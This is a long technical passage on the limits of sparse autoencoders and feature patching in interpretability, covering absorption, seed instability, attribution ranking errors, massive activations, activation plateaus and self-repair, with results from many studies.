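Even when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation perfectly, it may divide the activation up differently from how the model does. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using a task in which the model names the first letter of a word. They found a clear case of feature splitting at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, where one SAE feature responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L".

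Patching either feature alone can work only for some of the words. On a mixture of "lion" and "London", patching one feature might recover half of the effect on average, and patching both might recover all of it, even if later layers read a single "starts with L" direction. Splitting therefore lowers the beginning of the patch curve, as in the earlier example of one direction divided among forty entries. It doesn't change the curve's maximum, because copying all the features still copies all the pieces.

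Feature absorption is harder to notice. At layer 3, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It activated on most words that start with S but not on "short", a word the model can spell. A feature specific to the word "short" activated instead. Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction was only about a fifth of the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Removing the "short" feature affected the spelling task much more than removing any other feature. After they deleted the "starts with S" component from its direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

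This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Every occurrence of "short" is also a word that starts with S, so an accurate description needs two active features. Suppose their directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1. The penalty on the sum of coefficients is then 2. If the SAE has one entry that points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activation equally well with a single coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. The general "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on "short".

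Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. The SAE learned all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only alongside a more general one, the SAE merged the general feature into the specific one. They then found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* adds that absorption can be partial, leaving the general feature weakly active instead of inactive, and that it can occur even when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one.

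Suppose the clean prompt contains "short" and the corrupted one contains "tall". A researcher who has ranked the features over many words copies the "starts with S" feature from the clean run. That feature is zero in both runs, so the patch does nothing, even though the clean activation contains the "starts with S" direction. If absorption affects a fifth of the words in this way, patching the feature can recover at most 80 per cent of the effect on average, even when that direction carries all of it.

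Choosing the features separately for each prompt would include the "short" feature and recover much more. But copying that feature transfers the word's meaning along with its first letter, so the high score would also be misleading. As with splitting, copying every feature recovers as much as it would without absorption.

### Another seed, another dictionary

In the induction experiment on Gemma-2-2B, retraining the same SAE from different random starting values did not produce the same features. It should have if SAE features were the model's own variables.

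In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, differing only in their random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in almost all of them or almost none.

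Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable ones still damaged next-token predictions much more. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. This is reassuring for patching, as long as the task doesn't depend on such details, as spelling or copying tokens might.

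Although the unstable features did not recur, they spanned a similar subspace from one seed to the next. The SAEs seem to divide the same subspace into different features each time. If so, the number of unstable features in a patch would reflect the seed more than the model, and copying the whole subspace would make more sense. But the subspace is fairly large. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupied about 60 per cent of the stream, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones.

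Finding a similar direction in another SAE does not guarantee that an intervention will have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, separately removed its closest counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. Li counted the removal as carrying over if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

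The removal carried over for 12 per cent of the pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41 per cent at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70 per cent at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half as large. It never carried over when the second SAE had random directions. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it failed to carry over even for 208 of the 512 pairs whose directions matched well in both the encoder and the dictionary. Two features can add the same direction to the activation but be active on different parts of an image.

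If the second SAE had just split the feature into several, removing those pieces together should have reproduced the original effect. Li tried combinations of up to eight features, and also a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE. The weighted combination did better, but it raised the number of successes out of 2,560 only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104, and from 1,790 to 1,852. Splitting therefore explains little of the disagreement, at least for these image models. Their SAEs had between 76 and 552 active features per image patch, so the results may not apply to sparser SAEs for language models.

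### Concentration can come from training

An SAE's training objective is a deliberate choice, unlike its random seed, and it can make the same model look more or less concentrated. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on DINOv2's activations for video frames. The standard SAE treated every patch of every frame separately. Another had an extra loss term that encouraged the same features to be active at the same place in consecutive frames.

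For each SAE, they trained a linear classifier on the feature activations to recognise actions, such as pushing an object from left to right. They then set the features with the largest weights to zero and tested the classifier again without retraining it.

| Features removed | Accuracy with the standard SAE | Accuracy with the temporal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 10.9% |
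| 50 | 16.3% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 17.4% | 16.1% |

Removing 50 features from the standard SAE lowered classifier performance by 2.8 percentage points, while removing 10 from the temporal SAE lowered it by 9.3. Removing 10 random features had no effect for either SAE. DINOv2 was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the SAEs and the classifiers that use their features. The temporal loss seems to make a few features respond steadily across frames, so that the classifier relies heavily on them.

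The size of the contrast is less certain. For this test, Dokme and Vishwanath used the version of each SAE that was most sensitive to removal, which may exaggerate the differences. Removing 50 of the temporal SAE's features also did less damage than removing 10. This can happen in a classifier with many classes when some of the additional features had been pushing it towards wrong answers. Above all, the experiment measured how a separate classifier uses the features, not how DINOv2 itself uses them, so we can't infer from it how the corresponding patch curves would look.

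Interventions on language models provide some evidence as well. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares features that respond to a single token, such as one particular word, in two Gemma models. It matches 627 features from Gemma Scope with features for the same tokens from BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number at each token. Removing the BatchTopK feature changed the rank of its token by about 278 places on average, compared with 196 for Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope uses the JumpReLU design, but in a more controlled comparison of 142 features, JumpReLU features had a larger effect than ordinary TopK features (311 places against 200), so other details of the training probably matter too.

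Researchers often judge a dictionary by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that it reproduces. A dictionary with higher explained variance does not necessarily transfer more of a capability, because a small feature of the activation may influence the output more than a large one. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example in which explained variance and capability transfer diverge.

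Much of the information in the residual stream at a given layer comes from earlier layers. Poduval and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map that predicts a later layer from an earlier one, and trained the later SAE only on what the map failed to predict. To reconstruct the later activation, they passed the earlier reconstruction through the map and added the new SAE's output. In Pythia-1.4B, these residualised SAEs explained 78 to 86 per cent of the variance, depending on the sparsity setting, while ordinary SAEs explained 82 to 90 per cent.

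When reconstructions replaced the activations at four layers, however, the residualised SAEs preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity setting. With 320 active features per layer, cross-entropy rose from 2.260 to 2.398. In this test, each SAE received activations from an undisturbed run. In a more realistic test, later SAEs received activations that earlier replacements had already changed. There the ordinary SAEs did better with few active features, and the residualised ones did better with 160 or 320.

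The comparison did not isolate the effect of the dictionary, because the residualised reconstruction at a later layer also uses features from earlier layers. Even so, the method with the lower explained variance often preserved more of the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore have to measure directly how much behaviour a dictionary can preserve. An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In a synthetic test with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of them.

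### How much better dictionaries help

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether SAEs were useful on a practical task, and concluded that they were not. The task was to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma-2-9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some of the jailbreaks in the test were new to the detectors.

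A linear classifier on the full residual stream was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fit them and worked on similar examples, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

These results are ambiguous in the same way as a slowly rising patch curve. Harmful intent may not be one of the model's own variables, in which case the SAE could be working properly and the classifier on the full stream could be combining many separate concepts into a useful direction. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. But they also trained a linear classifier on the SAE's complete reconstruction. This classifier could use all the features at once, and it too did significantly worse on the new examples.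 The number of features can't explain that result, so the SAE must have discarded relevant information. The model itself may not use that information, because a classifier can pick up things that later layers ignore.

The DeepMind team decided to deprioritize SAE research, citing similar disappointing results elsewhere. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs at tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting spurious correlations and poor data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that lower reconstruction loss, the usual sign of progress in SAE design, may be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness.

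Defenders of SAEs reply that these are faults of particular dictionaries, and that better training can reduce them. Absorption is the best example. Chanin and colleagues found that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to eliminate it, but *Learning multilevel features with Matryoshka sparse autoencoders* (2025) changes the training objective. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones have to reconstruct the activation on their own. A small dictionary has no room for an entry for "short", so training favors keeping the general "starts with S" feature intact. On Gemma-2-2B, this reduced absorption and made it easier to erase chosen concepts, but made reconstruction slightly worse. Smith and colleagues, despite their pessimism, called it an optimistic sign.

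It also seems possible to reduce seed dependence. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features that recurred across many SAEs and used them to initialize new SAEs. After brief further training, the new SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones, and their features were far more stable.

Progress on what SAEs leave out has been slower. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and used a more powerful method to choose the coefficients. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The linear channel of Deng and colleagues had a larger effect, cutting the number of dense features by up to 84 per cent, but sparse features no longer describe 24 dimensions of the activation. The channel also helped when they added it to Matryoshka SAEs, which suggests that nested dictionaries alone do not solve this problem.

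Transcoders avoid some of the difficulties by describing what an MLP computes instead of what the residual stream contains. They may also help with a problem that single-layer patching can easily miss. According to *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a typical SAE feature is slightly sensitive to many features in earlier layers, and these weak connections can add up to a large effect. A capability could therefore depend on a few features at one layer and on very many at the layer before, unless training also rewards sparse connections. But transcoders also have reconstruction errors. Even with every feature in place, the adapters that Hu and colleagues trained typically fell short of the full gain in accuracy.

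The remaining option is to keep the error as an explicit term, as Marks and colleagues did in their circuits. Researchers can then measure how much of a gap the error accounts for, but not what the error contains. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the errors at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer, and could account for at most about 10 per cent of them.

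## How the top-ranked features are chosen

To copy a few SAE features, a researcher first has to decide which ones. If 200 features differ between the two runs at some position, there are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five of them, far too many to try. Researchers therefore give each feature a score and copy the ones that score highest. If the right features score too low, they don't get copied, even when the dictionary contains them.

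### Three ranking rules

The simplest score is how much a feature's activation changes. For one pair of prompts this is |Δf_i|, the absolute difference between the clean and corrupted values. To compare two collections of text, such as worked solutions and ordinary prose, researchers often use Cohen's d:

d_i = (mean of f_i in the first collection − mean of f_i in the second) / s_i

Here s_i is the feature's typical spread within a collection. By convention, a d of 0.8 counts as a large effect. Neither version uses the model's output.

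Attribution does. The gradient ∂m/∂f_i is the rate at which the metric m would change if feature i increased slightly in the run that receives the patch. Multiplying it by the difference gives an estimate of what copying the feature would do:

A_i = Δf_i × ∂m/∂f_i

This method is called attribution patching. It needs only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass to score every component at once (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Real patching needs a forward pass for each component, and a 70-billion-parameter model reading 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

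The third rule measures an effect directly. The researcher sets one feature to zero, runs the rest of the model and records the damage:

D_i = m(all features intact) − m(feature i set to zero)

The three rules can disagree completely. Suppose the metric is linear and four features matter or change:

| Feature | Corrupted value | Clean value | Effect on the metric per unit | Activation difference | Attribution | Damage when zeroed in the clean run |
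|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Feature A might respond to a detail of the landmark's spelling that no later layer uses, and C might respond to the sentence asking for a city. The gap in the metric between the two runs is 4. Ranking by activation difference puts A first, but copying A recovers none of the gap. Ranking by damage puts C first, but copying C also recovers none of it, because C has the same value in both runs. Ranking by attribution puts B first, and copying B recovers 75 per cent. B alone carries most of this capability, but the other two rules would make it look as if no single feature did.

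### Errors in attribution

Attribution is exact in this example only because the metric is linear. In a real network, the gradient approximates the effect of small changes, and a patch may be large. Kramár and colleagues identify two ways attribution misses important components, one of which is saturation. If an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even when the full patch would move the attention elsewhere.

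The other is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by 10 per cent, the estimated effect is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

Marks and colleagues found that attribution was accurate for most SAE features in Pythia-70M but underestimated effects in the early layers. They instead used integrated gradients, combining gradients from ten points between the two activations.

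More recent measurements, mostly on attention heads and neurons, are less reassuring. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution with real patching on 14 model-task combinations. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the spread of true effects, and was largest on factual recall. In GPT-2 small, one attention head that helps with indirect object identification ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution, so a researcher patching only the top 20 by attribution would have missed it.

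Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component, and correct for it with a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the metric's second derivatives. The correction moved the attention head up to 12th place. It usually helped, but on one task in Pythia-410M it raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent because the patch was too large for the approximation. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18 per cent.

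Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution only to decide which components to patch first, and then patching those components to measure their actual effects. This removes components whose attribution scores were too high. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to check for any whose scores were too low.

### Features for words that accompany reasoning

Chen, Plaat and van Stein ranked their chain-of-thought features by activation difference, as many studies of reasoning do. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, argue that this rule tends to pick features that respond to words that accompany reasoning, such as "wait" or "let", and that sparsity makes the problem worse.

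In their mathematical model, an activation during reasoning has two parts:

h = a v₁ + b g

The first part is a cue, which always points along v₁. The second part varies with how the model phrases and arranges its steps, so g is a random vector spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1. Even if the dictionary has an entry for every direction, a sparsity penalty of strength λ reduces each coefficient by λ/2 and sets any coefficient smaller than λ/2 to zero.

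With a = b = 1, a hundred varied directions and λ = 0.4, the cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. The varied coefficients are typically around 0.1, so about 95 per cent of them become zero, and the varied part keeps only about 1 per cent of its squared length. The rest of the varied part goes into the reconstruction error, which a surgical patch leaves out.

This argument shows how a gap could arise, but it depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If the model had a single direction for a reasoning step such as checking earlier work, the same mathematics would preserve that direction just as well as it preserves the cue.

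Ma and colleagues then tested real features. They took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly, and inserted a few of those tokens into ordinary web text. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became significantly more active. In the three main models, 23 to 66 per cent showed a large effect. These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because they tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by its strongest response.

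They then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted tokens. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, proposed what each feature might detect and looked for counterexamples to the claim that it detected reasoning. It wrote passages without reasoning that activated the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, and reworded reasoning passages until the feature barely activated. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features.

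The standard is strict, because a feature that did track reasoning might reasonably respond to "therefore", which is good evidence that an argument is under way. A determined search could probably find exceptions for features of many other concepts too. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning may be distributed over many features or represented nonlinearly, so their result is better evidence against the ranking rule than against the existence of reasoning features. If the top-ranked features mostly detect words, copying them could fail to transfer a skill regardless of how the model represents it.

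Strengthening the top three features one at a time in Gemma-3-12B did not help either. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. Two of these scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the intervention probably disrupted the model more generally.

### A feature for keys

A statistical test can show that a feature differs between two groups of runs, but not that the difference matters. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for SAE features that distinguish GPT-2 small's failures at indirect object identification from its successes. The model answered 239 of 300 prompts correctly. Of the 24,576 features at layer 8, 146 differed significantly between the two groups after a correction for multiple testing.

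The top feature had a Cohen's d of 2.93 and was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. Its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys. The prompts described one person giving another an object, and in 45 of them the object was "the keys". The feature barely activated on any of the other 255. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about keys and on only 19 of the others.

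The encryption feature alone, at this layer, does not explain the model's failures on the 45 prompts. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed it at every token, accuracy fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent, a difference of one prompt. Accuracy should have risen if the feature caused the failures. The word "keys" does seem to impair the model, since failure rates on these prompts stayed between 75 and 93 per cent in five separately generated sets.

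The 146 significant features are also less varied than one would expect from so many. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi left out the prompts about keys, only five features remained significant, although having fewer failures also made differences harder to detect. The top feature changed with the set of prompts, but every top feature was among the ten strongest in the original set, where the values of d were nearly tied. These features probably all respond to the same word. Removing one leaves the others in place, so the test doesn't rule out a joint effect.

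### Massive activations

Ranking by measured damage avoids features that merely accompany a behaviour, but it can be misled by massive activations, the few unusually large coordinates mentioned earlier. These occur at certain tokens, often the first, and help attention heads direct their attention there when there is nothing useful to copy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that massive activations can place up to 99.9 per cent of a middle layer's variance along a single direction, the first principal component.

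Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed and ranked the features by how much zeroing each one raised the cross-entropy on ordinary text. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Many SAE features generally depend on the seed, but here the features that seemed to matter most were the least reproducible.

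A two-feature example shows why. Let v be the dominant direction and u a direction at right angles to it, and suppose the activation is a·v. An SAE can represent it with one feature along v, or with two features that lean 60 degrees away from v on opposite sides:

d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u

d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

Setting both features to a reproduces the activation exactly, because the u parts cancel. Zeroing d₂ leaves 0.5a along v and adds an error of 0.87a along u. Since a is enormous, this error can be much larger than everything else in the residual stream. The feature then ranks near the top, although the damage comes from breaking up a pair that is an artifact of the SAE. An SAE trained with another seed may have a different u, and so different features.

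The evidence supports this explanation. In four of the most affected models, removing only the parts of the top 50 features at right angles to the dominant direction did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole features. The older type of SAE, which penalises the sum of the coefficients, barely has the problem, because the penalty is 2a for the leaning pair and a for the single aligned feature. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features found in another run rose from 6 to 95 per cent.

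They also removed the dominant direction before training a new SAE and added it back after reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the shared portion of the top 50 features from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Keeping the old SAE but ranking only the features not aligned with that direction worked about as well.

Switching to another ranking rule did not make the top features stable between runs. In Qwen-2.5-7B, none of the top 50 features by gradient times activation recurred in another run, compared with 94 per cent after removing the dominant direction. In Gemma-2-9B, 92 per cent of the top 50 recurred when features were ranked by the effect of zeroing each one, but only 16 per cent when they were ranked by gradient times activation.

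Delisle and Tan tested surgical patches with each ranking, which matters most for the gap between the two patches. They tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by copying five features from a sentence whose subject differed in grammatical number. They chose the five from the top 50, adding the feature that helped most at each step. A patch counted as successful only if copying from a control sentence, in which a different noun had changed, did not change the preference.

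| Model | Standard top 50 | Same SAE, aligned features excluded | SAE trained without the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from 0 to 32 per cent with the same model, dictionary, task and number of copied features. The standard top 50 features probably failed because they mainly represent massive activations, which would hardly change between two sentences that differ in one noun.

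Even the corrected rankings were based on damage measured on Wikipedia text rather than on verb agreement, so the best features for the task may not have been in the top 50. In Pythia-1.4B, copying one feature alone worked on 31.8 per cent of prompts, and the other four added almost nothing. Doubling the change to the five features raised the rate to 73 per cent. The single feature evidently moved the model towards the other verb form on many more prompts without changing its answer, which the success rate does not count.

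### Counting features by their share of attribution

Researchers can count how many features account for a given share of the total attribution instead of fixing k in advance. They sort the features by |A_i| and add up the values until the sum reaches, for example, 50, 80 or 90 per cent of the total. In the earlier example with contributions of 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and forty of 0.1, the counts are 3, 27 and 35. A low count at 50 per cent and a high one at 90 indicate a few strong features and a long tail of weak ones.

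Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used these counts to compare two versions of GPT-2 small. Both received the same additional training text, but one also learned to cope with small, deliberately harmful changes to its token vectors, a method known as adversarial training. Both solved more than 99 per cent of indirect object prompts. Elimadi trained an SAE on each and obtained these counts:

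| Model | Active features | For 50% of attribution | For 80% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,612 | 48 | 193 | 343 |
| Adversarially trained | 1,196 | 43 | 163 | 276 |

The adversarially trained model is more concentrated by absolute feature count but slightly less concentrated as a share of active features. It needs 23.1 per cent of its active features to reach 90 per cent of the attribution, compared with 21.3 per cent in the standard model. In both models, patching ten features would leave out most of the attribution, although part of the long tail may come from averaging over a thousand prompts with different names.

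Reaching 90 per cent of attribution is not the same as 90 per cent recovery. The total leaves out the reconstruction error, and it counts features that lower the metric as if they helped. Elimadi's other measurements illustrate how much the sign can matter. He ranked the connections between attention heads and MLPs by the absolute value of their attribution, gave the top ones their clean values and everything else its corrupted value, and calculated recovery:

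| Connections kept | 1 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.97 | −1.08 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Adversarially trained | −0.98 | −0.89 | −0.09 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

With 32 connections, both models did worse than with none. Elimadi suggests that ranking by absolute value included connections with negative effects. The start of the curve might have looked very different if the ranking had kept the sign.

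The table also shows that fewer SAE features did not mean a smaller circuit at every recovery level. With 512 connections, the standard model recovered more than the adversarially trained one, and both first reached 85 per cent at 1,000. The adversarially trained model had a clear advantage only at higher recovery levels, reaching 95 per cent with 2,000 connections where the standard model needed 16,000.

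### What a poor surgical patch establishes

When patching k features recovers little of the capability, it shows only that those particular features are not enough, because their recovery is a lower bound on what the best set of k could achieve. High recovery is much more informative, since one successful set proves that k features can be enough, at least on the prompts tested.

Checking the ranking is often practical. At a single position with 200 differing features, measuring each feature's effect takes 200 forward passes per pair of prompts. Over 20 positions and 26 layers, it would take about 100,000, so attribution becomes useful as a first filter. The researcher should then test the chosen set on new prompts.

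Even measuring each feature's effect exactly can miss the best set. If a later neuron stays off unless two features are both active, like the component C that needed both A and B, copying either feature alone does nothing and both have zero attribution. In this case, ranking by the crude activation difference would find the right pair, as would zeroing each feature in the clean run. Before concluding that a capability is distributed because a patch performs poorly, a researcher should therefore try several rankings and search over combinations, and even then the conclusion holds only for that dictionary.

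## What the rest of the network does with a patch

In the earlier example with 43 features, the contributions added up because the metric was a linear readout. In a real model, a patch passes through attention, MLPs and normalisation before it affects the output. These may not respond to a small change, or they may amplify or counteract it, so the recovery from patching several features together need not equal the sum of their individual recoveries.

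### Thresholds and redundancy

Suppose ten features each have the value 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, and a later neuron computes

output = ReLU(s − 8)

where s is the sum of the ten. The output is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run. Copying three features raises s to 3, which leaves the output at 0. Copying eight also does nothing, the ninth brings recovery to 50 per cent, and the tenth completes it.

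Now suppose that any one of the ten features is enough, so that the output is the smaller of s and 1. Two neurons can compute this as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). Copying any one feature recovers the full output, and removing any one from the clean run has no effect.

| Number of features | Threshold: recovery when copied | Threshold: loss when removed | Redundancy: recovery when copied | Redundancy: loss when removed |
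|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 9 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same ten features matter equally in both networks, and a full-residual patch recovers 100 per cent in both. Patching only three features recovers nothing in the threshold network and 100 per cent in the redundant one. Copying only the other seven features also recovers nothing in the threshold network, so those seven do not carry the whole capability. In the redundant network, full recovery from three features does not show that the capability is stored in one place.

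In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measure such departures from additivity by patching in both directions. Their interaction term is the loss from corrupting a component in the clean run minus the gain from restoring it in the corrupted run. For a single feature, this is 1 − 0 = 1 in the threshold network and 0 − 1 = −1 in the redundant one. They prove that the term is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly. Otherwise, its maximum size depends on how curved the response is and on how much the component and everything that bypasses it differ between the two runs.

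The interaction can be large. An attention head in GPT-2 small copies the correct name to the output in indirect object identification. Restoring this head in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29.

The results also depend heavily on the prompts. For verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word, the two directions of patching ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). The correlation fell to 0.51 for indirect object identification when the corrupted prompt contained no repeated name, and to 0.15 on the same task in GPT-2 medium. These results are for attention heads, but the same mathematics applies to SAE features. Adding up the effects of individual features is therefore probably more reliable for minimal pairs than for comparing a plain prompt with one that has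 three worked examples.

### Activation plateaus

Trained networks often behave somewhat like the threshold example. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated early residual-stream activations of GPT-2 small in random directions. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They changed immediately when the rotation started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. An activation plateau is a region in which moving the activation has little effect on the output.

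Training seems to create the plateaus. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found no plateaus in randomly initialised models, and the boundaries between plateaus became sharper with more training and in larger models. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) gradually moved an activation in GPT-2 Large from its value on one prompt to its value on another, using pairs such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt for much of the way and then switched abruptly to that of the second. For others, it changed steadily. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

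A surgical patch could fail because it leaves the activation on the corrupted run's plateau. Suppose 200 features with orthogonal directions differ by equal amounts between the runs. Copying five of them moves the activation √(5/200), or 16 per cent, of the distance from the corrupted activation to the clean one. If the plateau extends further than that, the patch does almost nothing, while the full-residual patch moves the activation to the clean run's plateau and recovers everything.

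One proposed explanation is that networks suppress the interference that superposition causes. A real activation has only a few active features, whereas a random disturbance adds a little to a very large number of them, so a network could remove most of the disturbance by filtering out small values. It should still respond to a substantial change in one of its own features. If this explanation is right, noise suppression would cancel a patch of a few SAE features mainly when the copied changes are weak or when the SAE's directions match the model's features poorly.

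Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by pushing activations along pairs of directions. They measured how large a push had to be to change later activations by a set amount, and fitted the formula

|c₁|^p + |c₂|^p = 1

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two parts of the push, each divided by the size it would need on its own. If p is 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be as large as a push along either one. If p is greater than 2, the mixture must be larger, so the network is more sensitive to the individual directions than to the mixture.

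In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for directions that separate concepts such as male and female, 2.28 for the most active SAE features, and 2.03 to 2.05 for random directions and principal components. The result for concept directions held in five other models. The effect is real but small, because at p = 2.42 an even mixture of two directions has to be only about 6 per cent larger than a single direction. If the formula also held for a hundred directions, the mixture would have to be about 50 per cent larger. The true effect could be stronger, because p was 3 to 3.4 in a toy network with known features and fell when the test directions were slightly wrong.

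It is less clear how well SAE features get past this filter. *Finding features in transformers*, a post from March 2026, reports that SAE features needed much larger pushes than concept directions to produce a strong response. This is compatible with p = 2.28, because p compares a mixture with its own parts and does not measure how sensitive the network is to those parts. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from SAE features do not behave like real ones when perturbed.

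The plateaus may also be unrelated to interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the network might pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones. Some of the early evidence has also weakened. The 2024 report found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to pushes towards other real activations than to random pushes. After Lee and Heimersheim studied better baselines in *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2* (2024), Heimersheim thought that the choice of baseline might explain most of the difference.

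None of these experiments copied a few features from one prompt to another, so we can't infer from them how often plateaus cause the gap. A direct test would be to multiply the copied feature differences by 1.5, 2 and so on. If recovery stayed near zero and then rose abruptly, that would suggest a plateau, provided random changes of the same size did not have the same effect.

### Self-repair

Later components can also compensate for an intervention, which is known as self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews earlier work on it. McGrath and colleagues (2023) observed it between whole layers of the model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed it partly to normalisation and partly to a few late neurons that normally counteract an earlier attention head and do so less once the head is removed. They concluded that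 self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

In GPT-2 small, three heads normally copy the correct name during indirect object identification. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing them changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

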